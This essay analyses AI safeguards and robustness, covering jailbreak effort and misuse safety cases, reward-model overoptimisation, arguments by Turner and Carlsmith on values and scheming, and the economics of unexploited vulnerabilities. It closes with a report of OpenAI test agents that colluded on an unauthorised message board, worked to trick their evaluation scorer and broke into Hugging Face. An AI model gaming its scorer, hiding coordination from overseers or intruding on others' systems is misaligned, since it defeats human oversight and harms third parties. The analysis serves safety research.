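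Even so, strong safeguards on the best models may give defenders time to repair software and prepare. The UK institute estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the safeguards on closed models work, defenders have roughly that long before anyone can use the same skill without restriction.

### Turning effort into expected harm

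Whether seven hours is enough depends on what the attackers would do with the answers and how badly they want them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could work this out. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example covers a hypothetical AI assistant and one kind of attacker, a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

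The developer first hires skilled testers and pays them for every harmful request they get the assistant to fulfil. Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent getting past the safeguards. The developer then estimates the yearly harm as

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) is the distribution of time that attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. This is the earlier expected-harm formula with more detail about the chance of success.

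In the model, safeguards reduce the risk by slowing attackers down. Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant makes Q useful requests a day, and getting past the safeguards for r requests takes an extra time E(r). Then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Novices reach the same chance of success, but later, and some will have given up by then. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant, subtracts the risk without any assistant, and deploys only if the difference is below the limit.

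In a hypothetical example, novices make 20 attempts a year, and each success does $1 billion of damage. Having to get past the safeguards increases 4 weeks of work to 12, and 12 weeks to 30.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Chance of success without AI | With unguarded AI | With guarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 40% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
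| 30 weeks | 10% | 5% | 30% | 10% |

Without AI, the expected number of successes is 0.18 a year. The unguarded assistant raises it to 1.6 and the guarded one to 0.36. The guarded assistant therefore adds $180 million of expected damage a year, compared with $1.42 billion for the unguarded one.

Only E(r), the time it takes to get past the safeguards, is measured in this calculation. Threat experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time attackers will spend and the chance of success without AI. They can use tests of the assistant's abilities to estimate how much it would help and how fast a novice would work. They can't survey attackers to find out how long attackers would keep trying, but the result depends on it. If 30% of the attackers in the example were willing to spend 30 weeks, and only 20% stopped at 12, the added damage would rise from $180 million to $340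 million without any change to the safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues admit all this. They call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is still generally more helpful than no model. That seems right, at least for comparing safeguards, because the same guesses about attackers apply to each one. The model is much less convincing as evidence that the total risk is below a particular limit. Cautious guesses would help, but Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies for no good reason.

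### Who has to make the effort

As with the attack on KataGo, only the first attacker has to do the searching. If an expert spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and posts it, and a thousand people use it, the work comes to about 25 seconds each. For example, the 15 minutes that Struppek and colleagues recorded for DeepSeek was the effort of reusing an old jailbreak that someone else had discovered.

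The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks. It scores the attacker's effort in two parts, rating each jailbreak from zero to three on how easy it is to discover and, separately, on how easy it is to deploy, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Two further scores cover how much capability the attacker gains and how widely the jailbreak applies.

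Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak suddenly becoming available, after which everyone partway through an attempt progresses as if the assistant had no safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, so a developer who can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month stays below it. One month is fast enough because the attacks they consider take a long time. If someone with a jailbreak could do the damage in a few days, a month would be far too slow, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

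The simulation also assumes that the leak doesn't attract more attackers. This is probably optimistic, since a published method that works could attract people who would never have looked for one. In the example above, a lasting leak would raise the expected successes from 0.36 to 1.6 a year, or to 3.2 if the publicity also doubled the number of attempts.

AI also reduces the effort needed to find the first jailbreak. The UK institute's new technique is automated, and FAR AI's $58 attacks came from software that combined known tricks at random. A figure in expert hours can therefore go out of date when someone builds a tool that does the expert's work, even if the model hasn't changed. Developers can use such tools too. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company attacked Astra with its own automated systems and also checked that jailbreaks from earlier tests no longer worked.

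Monitoring increases the attacker's effort further, sometimes by more than the filters do. In the safety case, the developer suspends and then bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and checks identities so that they can't easily open new accounts. If finding a jailbreak takes seven hours and gets 20 accounts banned, and each account takes ten hours to replace, the attacker needs 207 hours, 200 of them to replace accounts. Clymer and colleagues would measure the time added by bans separately. Testers keep their accounts but receive a time penalty whenever they would have lost one, and a second team finds out how long a replacement takes. Experts have to estimate how long illegal shortcuts, such as buying a stolen identity, would take, because testers can't try them.

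Bans do little to stop someone who starts with a published jailbreak that no filter detects, and nothing to stop someone running a downloaded model. The hypothetical developer therefore also pays people to report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever they are cheap enough that a novice might conceivably buy them.

Attackers can also switch to a different model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) makes this point about the gap between $58 and $14,000. Someone whom Claude refuses will probably try Grok, so the attacker's cost is that of breaking the weakest model that can do the job.

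The safety case counts only the risk that a new assistant adds, which is a problem when a rival's equally capable model is already available and easy to break. The existing risk is then high, so the new assistant adds little even if its own safeguards are poor. Every developer could make that argument about the others. The Forum's scale similarly gives a jailbreak zero for capability gain if it offers attackers nothing that existing tools don't.

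### When the price is only a deterrent

The $30,000 limit in the safety case concerns what attackers can afford. If every jailbreak cost more than that, a novice of the kind Clymer and colleagues describe couldn't pay for one, however much they wanted it. FAR AI's results don't show that jailbreaks cost this much, even for the two strongest models, because its lower limit on the cost is $14,000, which is within the novice's budget.

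The distribution f(t) describes how long attackers are *willing* to keep going, not how long they could. Someone who gives up after 12 weeks may have had the money and free time to continue for 30. When a safety case reaches a low risk estimate mainly because attackers give up, its conclusion is that attacks aren't worth the effort, rather than that attackers lack the resources for them. The same is true when experts judge that jailbreaking the assistant would take more time than its answers would save. A determined attacker could still do it, but a sensible one would get the information elsewhere, such as from a library.

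A war or a new extremist movement could make people more patient without giving them more money or skill. A limit based on their money and skill would still hold, but the estimated harm would rise, as it did in the example when more attackers were willing to spend 30 weeks.

Account bans and reports to the police also differ in this way. A ban takes up some of the attacker's time, and enough bans could use up all the time a novice has. Unless officers arrest the attacker before the attack, a report to the police works mainly by making the attacker afraid of prison. It may deter a fraudster, but it gives much less protection against someone who expects to die in the attack.

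## Evaluators attacked by the systems they score

People leave vulnerable systems alone for many reasons, such as fear of prison or easier money elsewhere. None of these reasons applies to a training process. Training therefore constantly searches for errors in the reward model, the model that scores a chatbot's answers, even if everyone involved means well.

Developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between two answers to the same question. The model gives each answer a score, and in the usual formula the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

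1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

A lead of one point therefore means that about 73% of people would choose A, and a lead of three points means about 95%.

### Why the search finds errors

Every score combines the quality of an answer with the reward model's error in judging it. Training uses only the total, so it favours an overrated answer as much as a really good one. Suppose all the answers to a question are equally good, and the scoring errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the reward model will overrate the top-scoring answer out of ten by about 1.5 points, and the top-scoring answer out of 1,000 by about 3.2. This happens even when nobody is trying to fool the model, because choosing the highest score from more answers tends to select a larger error. Researchers call this the optimizer's curse.

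*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out a mild case. If a score is the sum of quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent improvement is error. An answer that scores four points above average is then about two points better. Searching through more answers still improves quality, but by less than the score rises.

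Real reward models can do worse than this, because they learn from ordinary answers and then must score unusual ones. If longer answers were usually better in the examples people compared, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues had seen systems in other experiments learn to write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Once such errors dominate, further training makes the answers worse.

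So developers can't defend a reward model by claiming that nobody will attack it. They can only claim that the search will stop before it reaches the serious errors, and to support that claim they need to know how far the search can safely go.

### The curves measured in 2022

Gao and colleagues set out to measure this. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those choices. They then searched for answers that a smaller model scored highly and scored those answers with the gold model.

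The simplest search is best-of-n, in which the main system writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. To measure how far this moves the system from where it started, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold model's score closely followed

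true reward = d(α − βd)

α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward peaks at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10, where the answers are no better than they were before the search.

| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
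| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| about 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

The largest search in the experiments used 60,000 answers, so the last two rows go far beyond the data. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Smaller reward models had a larger β, and the answers they selected started to get worse sooner.

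Best-of-n leaves the main system unchanged and only selects from what it writes. Reinforcement learning changes the system itself, through many small updates, and the true reward then followed a different curve:

true reward = d(α − β log d)

It also needed a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare search methods. They add that a tiny but well-aimed change can substantially alter a system's behaviour with only a small KL divergence.

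Limiting the KL divergence is one way to limit the search. It keeps a system close to its starting point on average, but it puts no useful bound on the harm from rare answers. Suppose training makes a disastrous kind of answer a thousand times more likely, raising it from one in a million to one in a thousand, and changes nothing else. The KL divergence is then only about 0.006, a thousandth of the value for picking the best of 1,000 answers.

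The usual penalty for moving too far from the original model is a soft version of such a limit. In these experiments it did no more than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger main system did not exploit the reward model more. The gap between apparent and true reward was almost the same for systems with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. This is mildly reassuring, but they tested only two sizes, and both were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They thought more capable systems might one day do so, and that their curves might then no longer hold. The results come from an undirected search against the models of 2022, so they are weak evidence about a system that understands how people are scoring it.

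### How far the search can go

Training a reward model on more human judgements makes it more accurate, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much accuracy improves. Their reward models did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed a rule four years later. They again used a large model in place of people, this time with 70 billion parameters, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its choices. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence, the best true improvement grows roughly as

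√(the smaller of log M and K)

To double the improvement, a developer would have to quadruple log M. Starting from 1,000 comparisons, that means a trillion.

The rule also suggests stopping the search at a limit K that grows in step with log M, because a tighter limit wastes some of the data and a looser one lets the search reach answers that the reward model overrates. For best-of-n, the number of candidate answers should therefore grow about in proportion to the number of comparisons, so a developer who collects ten times as many comparisons can search about ten times as many answers.

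The rule matched the experiments well, much better than growth in proportion to M or √M, though for the smallest reward model the data couldn't separate it from growth in proportion to log M. It held approximately even when random noise reversed a third of the judgements. But Aouad and colleagues collected all the comparisons in advance, and they only selected among finished answers rather than training a main system.

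*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a more general case for limits. Most known examples of systems gaming their objectives are harmless, and developers can usually correct the objective. But the paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount prevents this and still produces valuable results.

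That supports limiting the search, as long as someone knows the right limit before the AI exceeds it. The proof also assumes a fixed goal, but developers can update a reward model during training.

### Can fresh feedback keep up?

A long exchange under Gleave's 2023 post was about updating the reward model. One commenter argued that training on human feedback does not need a robust reward model if people keep judging the system's latest answers. Weak robustness would then only mean that developers need more human judgements. The commenter thought that the number needed was falling as models grew, and that commercial pressure would reduce it further.

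Gleave restated the argument to check his understanding. When training exploits a flaw in the reward model, the resulting answers appear among those that people judge. People mark them down, and the reward model learns from those judgments, which removes the flaw. After enough rounds, the reward model should be robust.

The commenter accepted most of this but rejected the ending, arguing that the reward model never has to become robust. It only has to be right about the kinds of answer the main system currently gives. A harder search could always find answers that fool it, but nobody has to run that search. Each new batch of judgements lets training go a little further before the next batch arrives.

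Gao and colleagues had already estimated how much this might help. If developers split the training into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

true reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.4 and a total distance of 10, a single round gives a true reward of about 0.8. Two rounds give 3.6, and ten rounds give 10, because each round stops before the errors have much effect. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption, and they expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short. Still, the calculation suggests the commenter was right about the mechanism.

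Gleave agreed up to a point, but thought this could take an enormous number of corrections if the reward model needed a separate one for most of its flaws instead of generalising well from each. Suppose 20 features of an answer can each be present or absent, and some combinations fool the reward model. Twenty corrections might be enough if it can learn about each feature separately, but it would need about a million if it has to see every combination. In that case, Gleave said, developers might as well drop the reward model and train directly on human judgements.

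He also pointed out that models deliberately trained against attacks were still vulnerable, and saw no reason why feedback should do better by accident. The Go experiments fit this, since new adversaries still beat KataGo after nine rounds of defence. But those adversaries could practise against a frozen program for as long as they needed, while developers can pause a main system's training whenever they like and update the reward model. The Go results don't refute the commenter's argument, because it depends on that difference.

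Gleave's worry about cost applies more strongly to systems meant to outperform people. He suspected that feedback on the chatbots of the time mostly brought out abilities the model already had, which takes relatively little training. Teaching a model to do something no human can would take far more, and developers couldn't afford fresh human judgements throughout. They would have to rely on the same reward model for longer stretches, so the search would go further in each.

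The rule that Aouad and colleagues found gives him some support, since the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the square of the improvement. But part of that growth would remain even with a perfect judge, which would still have to look through exponentially many answers because excellent ones are rare. The theory behind the rule also treats every answer's quality as independent, so judging one answer provides no information about similar ones. A reward model that generalises well could do better than the rule predicts.

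#### Whether early errors persist

The commenter also asked why an exploited reward model would be dangerous, since the exploitation should only make the product worse. Exploiting a reward model takes no great intelligence, the commenter reasoned, so it should happen early, when companies have every reason to fix it.

Gleave answered that the damage might persist after the flaw is fixed. If training rewards bad behaviour even for a while, it may strengthen some part of the system that works against its makers. Once people notice the behaviour and start penalising it, further training might remove that part or teach it to fool the training process. Gleave presented this as plausible and offered no experiment to support it, but it is the main reason to doubt that weak robustness is only a matter of cost.

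Gleave had suggested a remedy. After each round, developers would keep the improved reward model but return the main system to its earlier state and train it again. They would move on only when people approved of the result, so the final system would never have gained anything from the exploit. He expected this to take many more human judgements than ordinary training. If it worked, it would prevent the lasting damage he worried about, leaving the commenter's question about the resources needed.

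The commenter thought direct preference optimization might avoid the problem, because it trains the main system directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model to exploit. Gleave suspected that the problem would remain in a less visible form, and he suggested measuring it the way Gao and colleagues had. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) did so for methods of this kind, using GPT-4 to judge which answers were better. Quality again rose and then fell, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for the systems' tendency to write longer answers didn't eliminate the problem. Gleave was right about over-optimisation, but the experiment doesn't show that the resulting errors are dangerous.

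Both relied on the people giving the feedback. If the main system learns to write answers that fool its human judges, more feedback makes the problem worse. If people can recognise the failures, and new judgements arrive before the search moves beyond the range where the reward model is accurate, the commenter's argument shows that training will not seriously exploit the reward model. But the reward model remains exploitable, and the protection lasts only as long as the developers keep supplying new judgements in time.

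### Values that steer a search

A trained AI may also run its own search, considering possible plans and choosing among them. Alex Turner argues in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* that such an AI wouldn't normally attack its own values: "Values steer optimization; they are not optimized against."

Turner uses "value" to mean anything that influences decisions across a range of situations. Someone who values candy has thousands of small habits, such as reaching for it when they see it or planning to get some when they are hungry. They would still value candy if they lost one of these habits. Turner doubts that anything in the person's head calculates a candy score that they could exploit by pushing it to its maximum.

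He illustrates the difference with a mother whose child neglects school. She could get the child to care about working hard, or to care about doing whatever she would *rate* as working hard. A child who cares about her ratings has a reason to look for mistakes in them. For instance, the mother might unconsciously rate a plan more highly because it involves an attractive gym teacher. Her ratings would have to withstand every plan that child could think of. A child who cares about working hard has no reason to exploit such mistakes, so that child's values only have to lead to reasonably good decisions.

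One objection is that many AI designs do calculate a score. A planner proposes courses of action, and a trained value function rates them by predicting how good the results would be. If the value function greatly overrates some strange situation, the planner will tend to steer towards it, for the same reason that best-of-n finds overrated answers. A language model that only predicts text may avoid this problem, but a system that plans ahead to outperform people probably won't.

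Turner's reply depends on the agent being reflective, meaning that it can reason about its own thinking. Such an agent also uses its values to decide which plans are worth considering. He imagines an AI that values diamonds and could simulate a hostile superintelligence, which would persuade it that running the simulation produces lots of diamonds. The AI can predict that this line of thought would leave it fooled and with fewer diamonds, so it works on better ways to make them. Turner's human example is a kind man who becomes abusive only in one holiday home and stays away from it because he knows this.

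This is a good argument against assuming that every capable planner will look for flaws in its own values. But it applies only if the agent already has the right values and can foresee which lines of thought would mislead it. Turner admits that the agent could still choose a bad plan by mistake, and that he has no satisfactory program for such a planner. He expects the mistakes to stay small because the agent isn't looking for them. That expectation becomes less convincing as the agent considers more plans, since a wide search turns up large errors even when the agent isn't trying to find them.

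The agent also avoids only what it would regard as being fooled. If its idea of a diamond differs from its programmer's, it may produce vast amounts of something the programmer considers worthless. The programmer would say that the agent had found a loophole, but the agent would see no error to avoid because it would be doing what it values.

Turner's argument doesn't protect a reward model during training either. He proposes creating the diamond-loving AI by rewarding an existing model whenever it collects diamonds. The training algorithm has no values and can't foresee anything, so it will reinforce collecting glass if the reward model accepts glass as diamond. The argument also doesn't help against outsiders, because an agent that carefully avoids misleading itself can still be misled by an email someone else wrote to deceive it.

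### The inputs an AI actually meets

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also thinks that an AI can be safe without perfect values. He argues this in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect training to produce a mix of strange motives that becomes catastrophic in a powerful AI. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic but wrote only for himself, finds the strange motives plausible but disputes how much follows from them.

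In his view, an AI has to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs "that the AI is in fact exposed to". A dangerous input is one that gives the AI a real opportunity to go rogue, for instance by resisting shutdown or seizing power. Odd behaviour on an input the AI never receives does no harm, and most odd behaviour isn't an attempt to seize power.

Carlsmith supports this by comparing two ways of using a concept. An image classifier whose concept of a cat is slightly off can still label nearly every photograph correctly. The concept would have to be much more accurate if someone searched for the image the classifier rated most cat-like, because the search would find the images where the concept was most wrong. He wants AI systems to use concepts such as honesty in the first way, as a filter that rules out bad actions. An honest person rules out lying and then chooses on other grounds, rather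 than looking for the most honest action possible.

He calls a slightly wrong version of honesty "schmonesty". An AI that cared about schmonesty might disagree with people about bizarre hypotheticals and still refuse every lie that mattered. Two honest people might also disagree about such hypotheticals, and that alone would be no reason to distrust either one.

If Carlsmith is right, the AI will not go rogue on the inputs it actually receives, though it might on others. His conclusion therefore depends on who chooses the inputs. He notes that altered pictures still fool image classifiers, but considers classifiers reliable enough for real use. That is fair for ordinary photographs but wrong when an attacker can supply the picture. Strangers can choose what to send an AI that reads email or web pages, so developers would also have to control what reaches it or what it can do. Carlsmith does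 want developers to restrict an AI's opportunities to go rogue as well as shape its motives.

#### The limits Carlsmith acknowledges

An AI can restart the search in pursuit of its own goals. Carlsmith expects people to want systems that pursue some results over years, such as making money, and a rule against lying or breaking the law excludes some ways of doing that. The AI may then find a harmful plan that the rule doesn't quite cover, which researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. Suppose the filter wrongly accepts one harmful plan in 10,000. An AI that considers a single harmful plan will almost certainly reject it. If it considers 10,000, and the errors are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets through. The AI's search can then find the filter's errors, much as optimizing against a reward model finds the reward model's errors.

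The rules also need the right weight. An AI that cares too little about honesty will lie when enough is at stake, while one that treats honesty as absolute may become so cautious about accidental lies that it is useless. Carlsmith thinks the weight should be finite, so a large enough temptation could outweigh it.

He also admits that his argument gives no extra protection against scheming, in which an AI behaves well during tests so that it can go rogue later. Even without scheming, developers have to train and test an AI mostly where it has no real chance to go rogue, and then trust that it will still behave well when it has one. Carlsmith takes some comfort from how well chatbots have coped with inputs unlike their training data, but that evidence comes mostly from systems that had little opportunity to take power. He agrees that the standard for an AI that might destroy the world has to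 be far higher than for an image classifier.

He is more hopeful about AI of intermediate ability. People can still restrict its opportunities, and it could help find safer methods. For superintelligent systems with strange motives, he thinks people "should be trying extremely hard not to bet on it".

His claim is harder to check than the one about fresh feedback. Developers can measure how far the main system has moved since the last batch of human judgements and stop training if it has gone too far, but they can't find out how an AI responds to a real chance of taking power without giving it one.

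## Exploitable systems that are left alone

A reward model is under attack throughout training. Most other vulnerable systems are attacked far less often, and some go unexploited for years. KataGo went about three years, apparently because nobody knew it had a weakness. But attackers also leave many known flaws alone, usually because exploiting them wouldn't be worth the effort or because the victim might retaliate. Such a system is safe only while the reason for leaving it alone holds, and some reasons last much longer than others.

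### Attacks that work but don't pay

In one survey, about 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Such passwords are easy to guess, yet far fewer than 20% of people were losing money to hackers. Florêncio and Herley tried to explain the gap in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011).

Security experts often say that a defence is only as strong as its weakest link. That is true when one attacker is after one person and can look for whatever that person has neglected. Most online criminals instead attack huge numbers of strangers at once, because reaching millions of people costs little more than reaching thousands. They can't tell in advance who has been careless, so the attack has to pay on average. If it reaches n people, the expected profit is

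profit = (1 − s)(p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) − C

where pᵢ is the chance that person i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that person, s is the chance that the bank stops the theft anyway, and C is the cost of reaching everyone.

Suppose 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as their password. A program can find the dog's name online for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack works on one customer in a million. If that customer's account holds $100 and 100 criminals have had the same idea, each can expect to make $1 for every million people attacked. Searching for the details of a million people costs far more than that, so a sensible criminal doesn't try, and the account stays safe despite its weak password.

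Other people's passwords can protect a user whose own password is weak. If everyone else chose strong passwords, attackers would no longer profit from guessing, and she could use "abcdefg" everywhere without harm. Florêncio and Herley conclude that all users can be sloppy, as long as they are sloppy in different ways.

Criminals may also ignore a profitable attack because they know a better one. Researchers found a way to make card terminals in Europe accept a stolen card without the right PIN. Thieves had little need for it, since the same terminals accepted American cards that had no PIN protection. A system that is safe for this reason can become a target when somebody fixes the one criminals preferred. After British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in sales without the card present rose steeply.

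Florêncio and Herley model only strangers who want money. They leave out attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, as well as skilled groups that pursue one target for months. Within those limits their explanation is convincing, and it suggests that low profits can protect people for a long time, since email users have been choosing bad passwords for decades.

AI weakens this explanation, though, partly because the explanation depends on people being careless in different ways. A million customers who rely on copies of the same AI agent share the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one of them can also work on many of the others.

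It also depends on personal attention being expensive. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley distinguished attacks that cost almost the same however many people they reach from attacks that take work on each victim. Attackers who work on each victim reach far fewer people, so they need to identify victims who are worth more than average. Suppose tailoring an attack to one person takes $50 of a criminal's time, and the average attack brings in $10. Attacking people indiscriminately then loses money. If an AI agent can do the same work for $1, attacking everyone becomes profitable, even though nobody's defences have got worse.

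### Do most organisations need robust models?

A company that uses machine learning must likewise decide whether defending a model is worth the effort. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies have no immediate need for robust models. A robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing.

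Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the company would give up for robustness. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack beats the ordinary model and that none beats the robust one. If all mistakes cost the same, the robust model is the better choice when

Ap > z

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even if training it costs nothing extra.

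Raff and colleagues admit that mistakes don't all cost the same. Someone who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, or a court may make them, but a fraudster will already have moved the money abroad. Their equation can be solved for other costs too, and the answer changes a lot:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Accuracy needed if an attack costs as much as an ordinary mistake | Accuracy needed if it costs 100 times as much |
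|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.99% | 94.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94.91% | 86.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 94.05% | 47.3% |

If a successful attack would be a catastrophe, it is worth accepting almost any loss of accuracy, or even not using the model at all. The other important number, p, depends on what potential attackers decide to do. A company could choose the ordinary model for good reasons and find a year later that it is the wrong choice because p has risen, even though the company itself has changed nothing.

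Raff and colleagues looked at eight published cases of attacks described as real or practical to show that p is usually low. In most, academics had carried out the attack or somebody had reported the flaw to the company, and nobody had clearly suffered harm. Often a criminal would have had no reason to copy the attack. For example, a printed patch on a hat can confuse face recognition, but it also draws attention from anyone watching. Raff and colleagues similarly argue that anyone with enough access to alter medical scans to fool a diagnostic model could more easily change the patient's record.

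In the one large theft among the eight, criminals used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a face check at a Chinese government tax office and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues think fingerprints or in-person registration would have helped more than a better model. But they found that robust models were one of the only options for an antivirus program, because anybody could install it at home and take it apart to see what it ignored.

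This is sound advice for a shop that wants to predict its sales. The evidence for it is weaker than the equation suggests, because Raff and colleagues used their own judgement to estimate the likelihood of each kind of attack, and published cases include only attacks that somebody noticed. They sensibly recommend that companies check a random sample of the model's decisions by hand, which gives a rough upper bound on p, but only for attacks from the past few months.

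Raff and colleagues also name organisations that should make robustness a priority now. Governments and their suppliers face other states, which have the resources to try every kind of attack at once. Banks and other rich targets are always under attack. Companies whose models are built into other companies' products are also on the list, because a hacker who compromises one of these suppliers can reach all its customers. For everyone else, Raff and colleagues expect that fooling the model will eventually become the easiest way in as ordinary security improves.

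### Holes that nobody fixes

In a comment under Gleave's 2023 post, VojtaKovarik considers what happens if a whole economy reasons like this while automating more and more work with AI systems that have vulnerable parts. VojtaKovarik thinks it is too optimistic to expect people to fix a hole whenever somebody is able to exploit it, and points out that even if they did, the world would be full of holes that only a more capable attacker could use.

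What VojtaKovarik expects instead is that owners will leave a hole alone even if many people could exploit it, as long as those people have better things to do. An attacker gives up whatever else they could have earned in the same time, which economists call the opportunity cost. So a hole stays open while

gain from exploiting it < cost of the attack + opportunity cost

Owners will also leave open the holes they don't know about, and those that attackers exploit without anyone noticing.

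None of this does much harm at first. But the unfixed holes accumulate, and many of them may become worth exploiting at about the same time. VojtaKovarik mentions that this could happen if the stakes rise, if attackers suddenly become much better at something, or if exploiting many holes together brings in more than exploiting each separately.

Suppose 1,000 security holes are each worth $10,000 to a criminal and each take 200 hours to exploit. A criminal who can earn $100 an hour elsewhere has no financial reason to attack any of them, because each attack would take $20,000 worth of time. If an AI tool then cuts the work to 20 hours, the cost falls to $2,000, and all 1,000 holes become profitable on the day the tool is released. The owners get no warning, because nobody has attacked the holes before. Real holes differ in value and difficulty, so the change would be less abrupt. How abrupt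 it would be depends mainly on how fast attackers' abilities improve.

VojtaKovarik lists several things that could go wrong in such a world. Criminals and states at war could cause more damage. Companies might suffer constant small exploits that nobody has a reason to stop, which could add up to a large loss. An AI company's safety measures could fail because of a hole in its systems. A misaligned AI otherwise too weak to take over might succeed by using the holes that everyone else had left open.

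There are, however, good reasons to leave some holes open. A company usually has far more holes than it can afford to close, and closing one that nobody would have used achieves nothing. Florêncio and Herley cite mathematical research showing that a defender who keeps moving money towards the parts under attack, without overreacting to the latest attack, can do about as well as with the best fixed plan. This holds even if the attackers know the defender's strategy and behave irrationally. Better AI tools also help owners find and close holes, sometimes before criminals find them.

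But the result holds only if the defender can survive several attacks and move the money freely. A shop that loses some credit card numbers can still improve its security next year. Gleave's definition concerns catastrophic outcomes, after which the defender may not get another chance. The defender also can't always shift resources quickly, since retraining a large model takes much longer than assigning an engineer to a different task.

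### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. The incident is a useful check on predictions about who will attack what, because the attackers weren't criminals, spies or activists.

The investigation with the most access to the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and around 700 of them took part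 in the attack.

The attack on Hugging Face had precursors. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, as Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* notes. The main part of the attack started on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a program scored their answers to hacking challenges. Some challenges seemed impossible, and much of the activity on the board was about tricking the scorer into accepting an answer anyway. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. METR and Redwood judged that it was "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", as quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Stealing the test answers seems to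 have been a lesser motive.

The scale of the attack is better established than that motive, which is inferred from what the agents wrote. Nearly all the data came from a single week, and the investigators needed AI to get through the transcripts. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that this AI was one of the models involved, and that the investigators had no access to the model behind about 95% of the activity. One commenter added that OpenAI had twice let the investigators come back for more information.

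#### Would a forecast have included them?

If someone at Hugging Face had listed the people who might attack the company in early 2026, the list would probably have included thieves, foreign intelligence services, rivals and bored teenagers. The forecaster could have asked what each stood to gain and whether they had better uses for their time. It's hard to see how the list would have included an AI at another company trying to find out how its test was marked.

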